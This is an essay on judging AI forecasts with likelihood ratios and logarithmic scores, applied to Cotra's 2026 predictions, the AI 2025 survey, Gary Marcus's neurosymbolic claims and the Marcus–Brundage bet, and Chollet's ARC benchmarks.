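A skeptic might give the prediction "no AGI this year" a 99% probability, while a bullish forecaster might give it 92%. If the year ends without AGI, the likelihood ratio is 99 ÷ 92, or about 1.08 in the skeptic's favour. A reader who started undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, should then be about 52% confident in the skeptic's view. Ten such years in a row would bring the odds to only about 2 to 1.

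Real bullish forecasters give similar numbers. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors forecast, published predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that an AI system would outdo the leading human expert in every field. Some forecasters she considers more bullish than herself told her that 10% seemed a bit high. A skeptic certain that neither would happen would therefore have disagreed with her by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

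A forecast with a later deadline can give skeptics much stronger evidence. If a bullish forecaster gives a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2035 and a skeptic gives 20%, then AGI not arriving by that date will favour the skeptic by 8 to 1. The two would first have to agree on a definition of AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the company's Greg Brockman was saying AGI had arrived.

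A milestone can provide more evidence in one year if the camps differ sharply on how likely it is. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a bullish forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI agents will complete half of a set of week-long software projects by December, and a skeptic gives 10%.

| Outcome | Bullish forecaster | Skeptic | Likelihood ratio | An undecided reader's new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
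| Agents reach the milestone | 60% | 10% | 6 for the bullish forecaster | 86% bullish |
| Agents miss it | 40% | 90% | 2.25 for the skeptic | 69% skeptical |

A reader can start out favouring one side. One who favoured the skeptic by 4 to 1 before the success would favour the bullish forecaster by 3 to 2 after it.

The hard part is establishing what each side expected. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This finding counts mainly against people who had treated the benchmark trend as a forecast of ordinary work. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the benchmark tasks as much "cleaner"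 than real work and expects horizons across all valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. People who relied on the trend but accepted those warnings already expected a large gap.

### What a run of safe predictions earns

The *logarithmic score* extends this reasoning to a whole record. A forecaster's score on each question is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it 60% scores −0.51 and one who gave it 10% scores −2.30. The difference, 1.79, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 6. If two forecasters answered the same questions, the difference between their total scores therefore measures how strongly the evidence favours one over the other.

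Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is a *proper scoring rule*, so a forecaster expects to do best by stating what she believes. If she thinks an event is 70% likely, she can expect a score of −0.61 for saying so and −0.93 for saying 95%. The logarithmic score is much harsher than the Brier score on extreme confidence, because a forecaster who gives 100% to an event that doesn't happen scores minus infinity.

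Now suppose the skeptic from the milestone example also made twenty safe predictions. All of them came true, and we can treat them as independent. The numbers are illustrative:

| Predictions that came true | Skeptic gave | Bullish forecaster gave | Skeptic's score | Bullish forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty safe ones | 98% each | 95% each | −0.40 | −1.03 |
| The software milestone | 10% | 60% | −2.30 | −0.51 |
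| Total | | | −2.71 | −1.54 |

The skeptic was on the right side of 20 of 21 questions, yet the evidence favours the bullish forecaster by about 3 to 1. It would take 58 safe predictions to offset the one milestone the skeptic got wrong.

A count of hits and misses doesn't show how likely the rival camp thought each outcome was. In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that challengers would make no meaningful dent in Nvidia's market position, and also that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks. Each counts as one hit, though few people in either camp would have bet against Nvidia. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is more candid about a safe prediction. The *AI 2027* scenario had described companies training models to follow a written specification, which was already happening when it came out, and the grading calls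 this prediction "an easy one". Marcus's score of 16 out of 17 should be weighed in the same way, but neither he nor a rival gave probabilities.

### Several hits from one trend

We can multiply likelihood ratios, or add logarithmic scores, only if each prediction provides separate evidence. Suppose that for each of five benchmarks, a bullish forecaster gives an 80% chance that models will pass a certain score, and a skeptic gives 40%. Models pass all five. Each success has a likelihood ratio of 2, so multiplying them gives 32 to 1 in the bullish forecaster's favor.

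That figure is far too high if one general improvement drives all the scores. In the extreme case, models pass either all five benchmarks or none. The bullish forecaster then gave an 80% chance of passing all five and the skeptic gave 40%, so the five successes together favor the bullish forecaster by 2 to 1.

Most real cases fall between these extremes, so we should ask what each side would expect from the second benchmark after seeing the first. The skeptic might now say 75% and the bullish forecaster 90%. The second success then has a ratio of only 1.2, which gives the two successes a combined ratio of 2.4 instead of 4.

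Scores on different AI benchmarks tend to rise together. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone* (Donahue, 2026) used only general capability scores to estimate a 16-hour time horizon for Anthropic's Mythos model before METR had measured it. Across 14 earlier reasoning models, a curve based on those scores accounted for about 98% of the variation in time horizon. A forecaster who correctly predicts both the general score and the time horizon has therefore made little more than one successful prediction.

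The link isn't perfect, which leaves room for more informative predictions. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where an Anthropic model had reached 167. Anyone who had predicted that mathematics would pull ahead of software engineering would deserve separate credit, because that result doesn't follow from a general trend.

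Skeptics' successes can overlap in the same way, as the many claims about hallucinations on Marcus's blog illustrate.

### The 2021 forecasts on MATH

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest to forecast progress on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters took part and earned money under a proper scoring rule. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for the end of June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*.

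They also predicted 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and the best model scored about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of their forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on robustness, which the contest measured by how well models classify images altered to fool them.

Part of the surprise on MATH came from timing, since Google published its 50.3% on the day the forecasts fell due. The contest's website also made it hard to enter a wide range of possible scores. But Steinhardt had separately paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, to predict the 2026 score without that restriction, and the group gave about a 75% chance that it would be below 50.3%, the level already reached in 2022.

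The result counts heavily against anyone who had confidently expected slow progress in mathematics. Nobody had recorded what typical machine-learning researchers predicted, but Steinhardt suspects they would have done even worse than the forecasters. He recalls someone calling the dataset pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

It is harder to say how much credit the bullish camp deserves. Eli Lifland, who had also made a forecast for MATH and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented that even with a better interface, 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile. A result that surprises everyone can still favour a camp that gave it a 4% chance over one that gave it 1%, but we need both numbers to tell, and the contest didn't collect forecasts from rival camps. Skeptics who had stressed that models are easily fooled could fairly point to the robustness result.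 Steinhardt responded by registering his own forecasts for the following year, as he explained in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

### The AI 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, an organisation called AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand a year later, and 421 took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

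| Measure | Level at the start | Median forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% | Too bullish |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too cautious |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too cautious |
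| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too cautious, by about half |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two groups of forecasters erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3's score while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had already beaten the median of the earlier forecasts, which were for a full year later. People who answered after the announcement predicted too high a score.

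The benchmark results barely separate the camps. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040, so few of them were skeptics. Respondents who gave dates after 2030 scored slightly better than the rest, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). One reason the gap is so small is that people who expect human-level AI at different times can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. The benchmark results also tend to move together, so five fairly accurate median forecasts are less impressive than they would be if the results were independent.

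The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified should count only slightly against people who expected models to master that test by the end of the year, because 87% of the respondents who gave an 80% range included the true score in it.

Revenue was a bigger surprise. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the true figure. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the miss. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have produced at most $19 billion even from the corrected base.

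A group with mostly short timelines had underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. This is a problem for skeptics who expected little commercial demand, and a smaller one for those who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect slow diffusion, because companies can buy AI long before it changes how much they produce. The bullish camp can claim a successful prediction only if its members had put a higher probability on $30 billion than skeptics had.

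### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third in that survey. She judged that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high and her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, much too low. In January 2026 she registered new forecasts, including a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

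In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But the model had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

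On 20 November, METR published new measurements using longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means 40 hours, models have passed the forecaster's January median and reached the top of her range. She was too cautious in January and overcorrected in March, since the same trend implies only about 50 hours by the end of December.

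The January miss still favours Cotra over anyone who expected progress to stall. She had given a result of 40 hours or more about a 20% chance. If a skeptic had given it 4%, the likelihood ratio would be 5 in her favour, even though the result was well above her median. If a more bullish forecaster had given it 50%, the ratio would be 2.5 in that forecaster's favour. The result is almost no evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect capabilities to keep growing.

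Cotra also chose ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the easier five by the end of the year, and about 20% for each of the harder five. In August she checked their progress on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

| Area | Task at about 80% | Status in August | Task at about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
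| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Arguable |

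If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. The August results fit that well, with more than four months left. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

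The mathematics paper could matter most. AI agents had proved or refuted more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra felt that they had beaten her prediction "in spirit". Others replied that agents couldn't yet explain their results well enough to write the paper. Her wording requires a paper, so the strict entry for August is "not yet met". If the prediction comes true, a skeptic who gave it 5% will lose to her by 4 to 1, while a skeptic who gave the Olympiad problem 60% lost by only 1.3 to 1. We shouldn't simply multiply those ratios, because both tasks depend on the same improvement in mathematical reasoning.

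Some people whose views Cotra respects told her in January that her forecasts were probably too bullish. If they had written down their own probabilities, we could now say how much the results favour her forecasts over theirs.

### Commentators who give no probabilities

Most public commentators never give a probability, so we have to work from their words. The record of the forecast should keep the original wording, but when we weigh the result we can translate that wording into a range of probabilities and try both the lowest and the highest.

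Suppose a skeptic says that models will "probably" not reach a certain score, and a rival gives a 40% chance that they won't. "Probably" could mean anything from about 55% to 90%. If models fall short, the likelihood ratio is between 1.4 and 2.3 in the skeptic's favour. If they reach the score, it is between 1.3 and 6 in the rival's favour. In either case, we know which side gained, but not by how much.

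Other phrases commit the speaker to almost nothing. In 2023 Taylor wrote of a test prompt, "Wouldn't be surprised if this exact prompt got solved". That fits a probability of 15% as well as one of 60%, so neither outcome can count for or against it. But she added that something similar and easy for humans would "probably" remain unsolved, which commits her to more than 50%.

Very strong words are easier to convert into probabilities. Nobody can reasonably read Musk's "for sure" about superintelligence by the end of 2026 as less than 95%. If 2026 ends without superintelligence, he will score −3.0 or worse on that statement, however much he softened it later.

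A bet can reveal a probability that the bettor hasn't stated. Someone who risks $900 to win $100 on "no AGI this year" presumably thinks it at least 90% likely, and whoever accepts presumably gives AGI at least a 10% chance. A refusal is weaker evidence, because a person who expects AI to transform the economy soon may decline to bet on it if money would be worth less to them afterwards. One reader who offered Cotra a bet of up to $10,000 against short timelines suggested looking for terms that would suit them both, since the reader could invest the money and Cotra could take out a loan.

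Numbers from one member of a camp can fill a gap in another member's forecasts only if the two share a core and endorse the same predictions. Otherwise, borrowing them repeats the mistake of treating a camp as one speaker. If reasonable readings of the forecasts leave it unclear which side gave the result the higher probability, neither side should get credit for it.

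## When a critic counts a new system as confirmation: Gary Marcus and neurosymbolic AI

Forecasters usually revise a claim to explain a failure. A critic can also revise a view by claiming that it predicted a rival's success, and this kind of revision is easier to miss. For about thirty years, Gary Marcus has argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Since 2024 he has presented several leading AI systems as proof that he was right. Some of his critics read the same announcements as a surrender.

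Marcus claims that making neural networks bigger and training them on more data will not be enough, and that AI also needs symbolic components. These claims need to be judged separately, because someone could accept the first and reject the second, for example by expecting a better kind of neural network to supply whatever is missing.

### What Marcus wrote before the events

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, including its need for huge amounts of data and its trouble telling causes from correlations. He thought the method "may well be approaching a wall", but he gave no date, and nine of his ten headings described deep learning only "thus far".

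One of his experiments, from 1997, shows what he thought was missing. He trained small neural networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers. They learned to copy those and some other even numbers, but when he gave them 15, they output 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so no training example had ended in 1. A line of ordinary code that sets *y* equal to *x* works for every number because the variable *x* can stand for any of them. Marcus calls this kind of operation on variables *symbol manipulation*.

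Marcus's remedy in 2018 was tentative. He wrote that the "right move today may be to integrate" deep learning, which is good at classifying what it perceives, with symbolic systems, which are good at inference. This was one of four suggestions, and he didn't say what the combined system should look like.

Marcus (2020) was firmer in *The Next Decade in AI*, where he wrote that robust AI requires symbol manipulation. He described four steps towards robust AI: a hybrid architecture, a large store of abstract knowledge, reasoning, and *cognitive models*, which are internal records of the things in a situation and how they change. He said hybrids might be necessary but were "surely not sufficient". His central claim was that AI systems without cognitive models would "forever resemble GPT-2", OpenAI's language model of 2019. When he told GPT-2 that two of six frogs had left a log and three more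 had joined, it gave the new total as seventeen.

Marcus also named a result that would count against him, which few people in this debate do. Suppose a neural network succeeds and researchers work out how. If its parts correspond to variables and operations on them, he wrote, both neural networks and symbols have won, but if none of them do, symbols have lost. The test favours Marcus, because a single matching part would be enough to prevent a loss and researchers may struggle to tell what matches. It also applies only to a neural network on its own, so a network that calls a symbolic program can't count against him.

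In March 2022 the magazine Nautilus published Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. "We may already be running into scaling limits", he wrote, citing research in which larger models improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Hybrids seemed to him "the best way forward". As evidence he described a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1. Again he set no deadline or threshold.

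### What he counted as vindication

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) welcomed both as hybrids. He had good grounds, since DeepMind itself had called AlphaGeometry "a neuro-symbolic system". He also pointed out that people had translated the problems into formal language for the systems.

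AlphaProof is Marcus's best case of anticipating a new system. In 2023 he and the AI researcher Doug Lenat listed five ways to combine language models with symbolic reasoners. The first was to have the reasoner check the model's answers, and AlphaProof works along those lines. But a list of promising designs is weaker than a forecast that one of them will beat the alternatives.

A year later Marcus published *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 are language models that can use outside software. When o3 writes a Python program and an interpreter runs it, Marcus counts the pair as a hybrid. He quoted François Chollet, who considers such a combination "obviously" neurosymbolic. Marcus added that adding an interpreter to a language model might not lead to AGI, and that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor.

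In April 2026 Marcus made his boldest claim in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. It concerned Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, whose source code had leaked. He singled out a 3,167-line file, much of it IF-THEN rules with 486 branch points. He called this "massive vindication" and wrote that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

The leak doesn't show that the rules make the agent good. Nearly every software product contains a lot of conventional code, and Marcus himself called this code "a mess". To find out, somebody would have to put a weaker language model inside the same program, or the same model inside a simpler program, and compare the results. Marcus reported no such comparison.

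The systems differ in how they divide the work, and each has a different precedent in his earlier writing:

| System | Neural part | Symbolic part | Closest precedent in Marcus's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Suggests ideas for a proof | A deduction engine works out what follows | The 2018 proposal to leave inference to symbols |
| AlphaProof | Feeds a search for proofs | Searches, and checks proofs in the language Lean | AlphaGo, a Go program that he called a hybrid in 2020 |
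| o3 with Python | Reasons and writes a program | Runs the program | OpenAI's Rubik's cube robot, which left the solving to a separate algorithm (2020) |
| Claude Code | Writes and edits software | Fixed rules surround the model | Google Search, a mixture of both methods (2020) |

### Whether he widened the category

In an online discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called the argument a surrender. If a Python interpreter is a win for Marcus, the commenter wrote, then the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. Other critics say that Marcus spent years calling language models the wrong approach and has retreated to the much weaker claim that these models benefit from running code. They add that nobody needed a theory of symbols to foresee this, because around the time of GPT-3, in 2020, people were already discussing language models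 that write code for other software to run.

Marcus replies that he always proposed hybrids. Marcus (2026) wrote on X in May that he saw the new tools as "absolute vindication" of a thirty-year argument, and that people would soon forget they had ever disagreed. His earlier writing supports him on the main point. In 2018 he wrote that he didn't want to abandon deep learning, and by 2020, before o3 appeared, his examples of hybrids were broad enough to include a language model with an interpreter.

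But such a broad category was always easy to satisfy, and he has since broadened it. In the o3 essay he suspected that GPT-4 was not purely neural, because it probably had symbolic filters in its guardrails. He also counted a system as borrowing from symbolic AI if it was trained on data generated by symbolic rules or tried several solutions before combining the results. By that standard, hardly any commercial model is purely neural.

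The broader standard also makes some language models' errors count as failures of hybrids, which Marcus doesn't accept. In July 2024 he blamed the errors of models at GPT-4's level on the inherent nature of language models. If those models were already partly symbolic, he can't fairly blame only the neural network for their errors while crediting symbols when a mixed system succeeds.

In the o3 essay, Marcus also changes the meaning of "tool". He repeats a 2018 passage that describes deep learning as "one tool among many", and says that people are finally pursuing this "tool-driven" vision. But the tools in that passage were methods that researchers could choose between, whereas by 2025 they were programs that a language model calls. The division of labour had changed too, because Marcus had expected neural networks to handle perception and symbolic systems to handle inference, but o3 works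 out what to do and writes the program, and Python only runs it.

### What his opponents had denied

Marcus's argument is stronger when he cites what other people said. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared symbols to the ether, which physicists had long since abandoned. In 2018 he likened hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. He said recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Anyone who shared that view should have been surprised when AI companies connected their models to Python interpreters and got better results, so on this point the evidence favours Marcus over Hinton.

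Other opponents objected more narrowly to building logic into the network itself. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2024 that logical reasoning is incompatible with gradient-based learning. That kind of learning improves a network through many tiny adjustments, but logic allows only discrete steps. A model that sends a finished program to a separate interpreter avoids this problem, so its success doesn't show that LeCun was wrong.

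Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, as saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Sutton objects to knowledge written in by hand, but a Python interpreter contains no such knowledge of crosswords or geometry, and the model writes the program itself. The hand-built rules in Claude Code are closer to what Sutton had in mind, which is another reason to want the missing comparison.

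Both sides can claim the same successes. Sutton used games as evidence that general methods with enough computation beat human knowledge, while Marcus counted AlphaGo as a hybrid. Models' use of software also doesn't count against bullish forecasters who always expected models to use it, as people do.

### How far models get without tools

A better test is whether models keep improving without symbolic help. Their progress should stall if neural networks need that help to reason well, and continue if it is only convenient.

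Much of the evidence Marcus cites compares models with and without tools at a single point in time. Apple researchers asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, without writing code. The models failed at eight rings. Another group let models such as o3 write code and got much better results. This shows that writing code helps models, as it also helps people.

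Marcus did make one claim about the trend, after xAI launched Grok 4 with a graph of scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. He concluded that scores without tools were levelling off far below the maximum as training grew, and that tools raised them dramatically. xAI reported about 25% without tools and about 39% with them. Four months later Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. The companies built their models differently, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gain, but scores without tools had not levelled off.

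The Mathematical Olympiad gives a closer comparison because Google DeepMind attempted it in successive years. In 2024 its hybrid systems reached silver-medal standard on problems that had been translated into formal language. In 2025 a version of its Gemini language model reached gold-medal standard working entirely in ordinary language.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" and published an analysis by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport thought the technical news was that the model wrote out a very long chain of reasoning, without the intricate software that most earlier systems had around them. Mathematicians then found the counterexample in the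 transcript and rewrote it as a short proof. Newport still expected smaller models with more powerful software around them to win out.

The results of autumn 2026 are harder to classify, because language models and symbolic software both took part. If Lean only checks a finished proof, it does the job of a human referee. But if it corrects the model during the search or supplies the rewards in training, it may be part of the reason the model succeeds.

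OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They reached their solution after 88 hours. Translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours, so the formal check of the whole proof came after the discovery. OpenAI doesn't report how much the agents relied on running code or how well they would have done without it.

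When OpenAI released many more mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) asked in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* whether the model had produced each proof in one attempt and then sent it to Lean, or had gone back and forth with Lean. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". The question is a good one, but because he allowed for both possibilities, he can't later count either as a successful prediction.

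The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November relied much more visibly on symbols. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's models, which produced 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no version in ordinary language, and that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof. Without Lean, mathematicians would have had little reason to trust the proof.

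In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed that Alpöge had guided the models for months, and he doubted that current AI could have done it alone. This fairly corrects people who credited the AI with everything, but it concerns human rather than symbolic help. Marcus also repeated Alpöge's claim that the proof was 250,000 pages long. A day later, Alpöge admitted that this was a joke and that the proof was about 60,000 pages.

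People disagree about how widely such methods will apply. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. If the gains instead stay within mathematics, the narrower of Marcus's two October explanations will look right.

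### A verdict on each claim

Marcus's negative claim has become harder to refute. In a 2022 essay he suggested that scaling might already be close to its limits, and he listed reasoning among the weak points. Less than four months later, Google reported a result on the MATH benchmark far above what forecasters had predicted. By July 2025 he was describing the essay as an argument that more pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, would not by itself cure reasoning errors and hallucinations. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. These later versions are easier to defend than the 2022 warning, but they have no deadline.

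Marcus deserves credit on hallucinations. He warned in a 2001 book that neural networks without separate records for individuals would produce them, and language models still do. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus continue to argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need". Nobody can now test that idea in its original form, because companies added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before finding out how far pretraining alone would go.

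The weak form of Marcus's positive claim, that hybrids are useful, came true. It isn't ad hoc, because he had argued for it years earlier and given reasons. He deserves only modest credit for it, since many of his critics expected the same thing. The strong form, that AI needs symbolic components, is less well supported, and the 2025 Olympiad result in particular is hard to reconcile with it.

A defender of Marcus could say that written reasoning is itself symbolic, or that the networks have learned to manipulate symbols internally, which the 2020 paper allowed for. Either could be true, but the networks would then have acquired the ability through training, and Marcus would lose much of his case that engineers should add symbolic parts.

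Marcus's central claim from 2020, about internal models, is now the hardest to defend. In July 2025 he wrote that AI still lacked proper ways to build such models. A little over a year later, AI systems were helping to settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Either those systems have internal models, or AI can do much more without them than he thought.

Marcus's best defence is that he was writing about reliability in open-ended situations, and that mathematics is different because software can check each step. He had already drawn this distinction in 2020, before the new results, when he contrasted games such as Go with open-ended tasks such as interpreting a news story. The defence also implies a prediction that these systems will stay much less reliable wherever software can't check their work.

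### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has staked money on a different claim, that AI will not soon match people across the board. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage published the terms of a bet. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- Four tasks are ones they might expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies without inventions, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
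- Two require professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without imaginary cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four test the limits of human ability: writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, making a Nobel-level discovery, and translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

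Brundage therefore needs at least two of the hardest four. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Each man has promised to donate his own sum whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. That makes the odds weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence, which they would put at 91% or more if only the loser donated. The announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's probability from the odds.

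The bet is still open. Taylor records Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Marcus then judged that none had solved more than four, "or maybe any". That was his own assessment, and the bet leaves the decision to a panel that both men must agree on. No ruling from that panel seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The autumn's mathematical results bear on two of the hardest tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 17 hours of work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that translating proofs is within reach, though the clarified terms require success on all 20 papers from different areas. The discovery task allows "little or no human involvement", which rules out the Riemann proof because Alpöge guided the work for months. The Navier–Stokes agents come closer, since people mainly chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed on useful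 ideas. The judges would still have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

Whoever wins, the bet won't settle the argument about symbols, because the terms let a system use any mixture of neural and symbolic parts. A bet about symbols would compare two versions of one system on the same tasks, with one version barred from running code or using a proof checker.

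## When a solved test is replaced by a harder one: Chollet's ARC benchmarks

Marcus judges systems that other people build, and he has rarely set a standard in advance. François Chollet publishes tests with scoring rules, which usually settle whether a model passed. People still argue about what it means when a model passes and Chollet releases a harder test.

### Intelligence as efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone proves little about intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn the game, but a chess program may contain only the results of its programmers' thinking. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice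 at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

Chollet didn't present this definition as the only correct one, and no experiment could refute it. His testable claims are about which machines will learn efficiently and what else those machines will be able to do.

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles, to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains scattered small shapes, and the second contains only the shape that appears most often. The solver then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to draw its partner with every cell correct. The puzzles need no language, only ideas that he thinks people are born with, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each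 puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

In the same paper, Chollet recommended treating ARC as a problem of *program synthesis*, which means generating a program from examples of what it should do. Researchers would first have to hand-code concepts such as symmetry into a special programming language, a step he considered critical to progress in general AI. He also suggested that a machine with human-level scores on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called these claims "highly speculative" and said they might prove completely wrong.

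### Three tests and their scores

Chollet later set up ARC Prize with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, to run contests and test new models. Most of the late-2026 scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the lower figure for ARC-AGI-3.

| Test | Released | Early scores | Best-known later scores | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
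| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | GPT-3: 0% (2020); GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | o3: 75.7% and 87.5% (December 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3 at a low setting: about 4% | Contest winners: 24% (2025) and 91% (2026) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models: below 1% | GPT-5.6: 7.8% (July 2026) | 100% or 70.3%, depending on the set-up |

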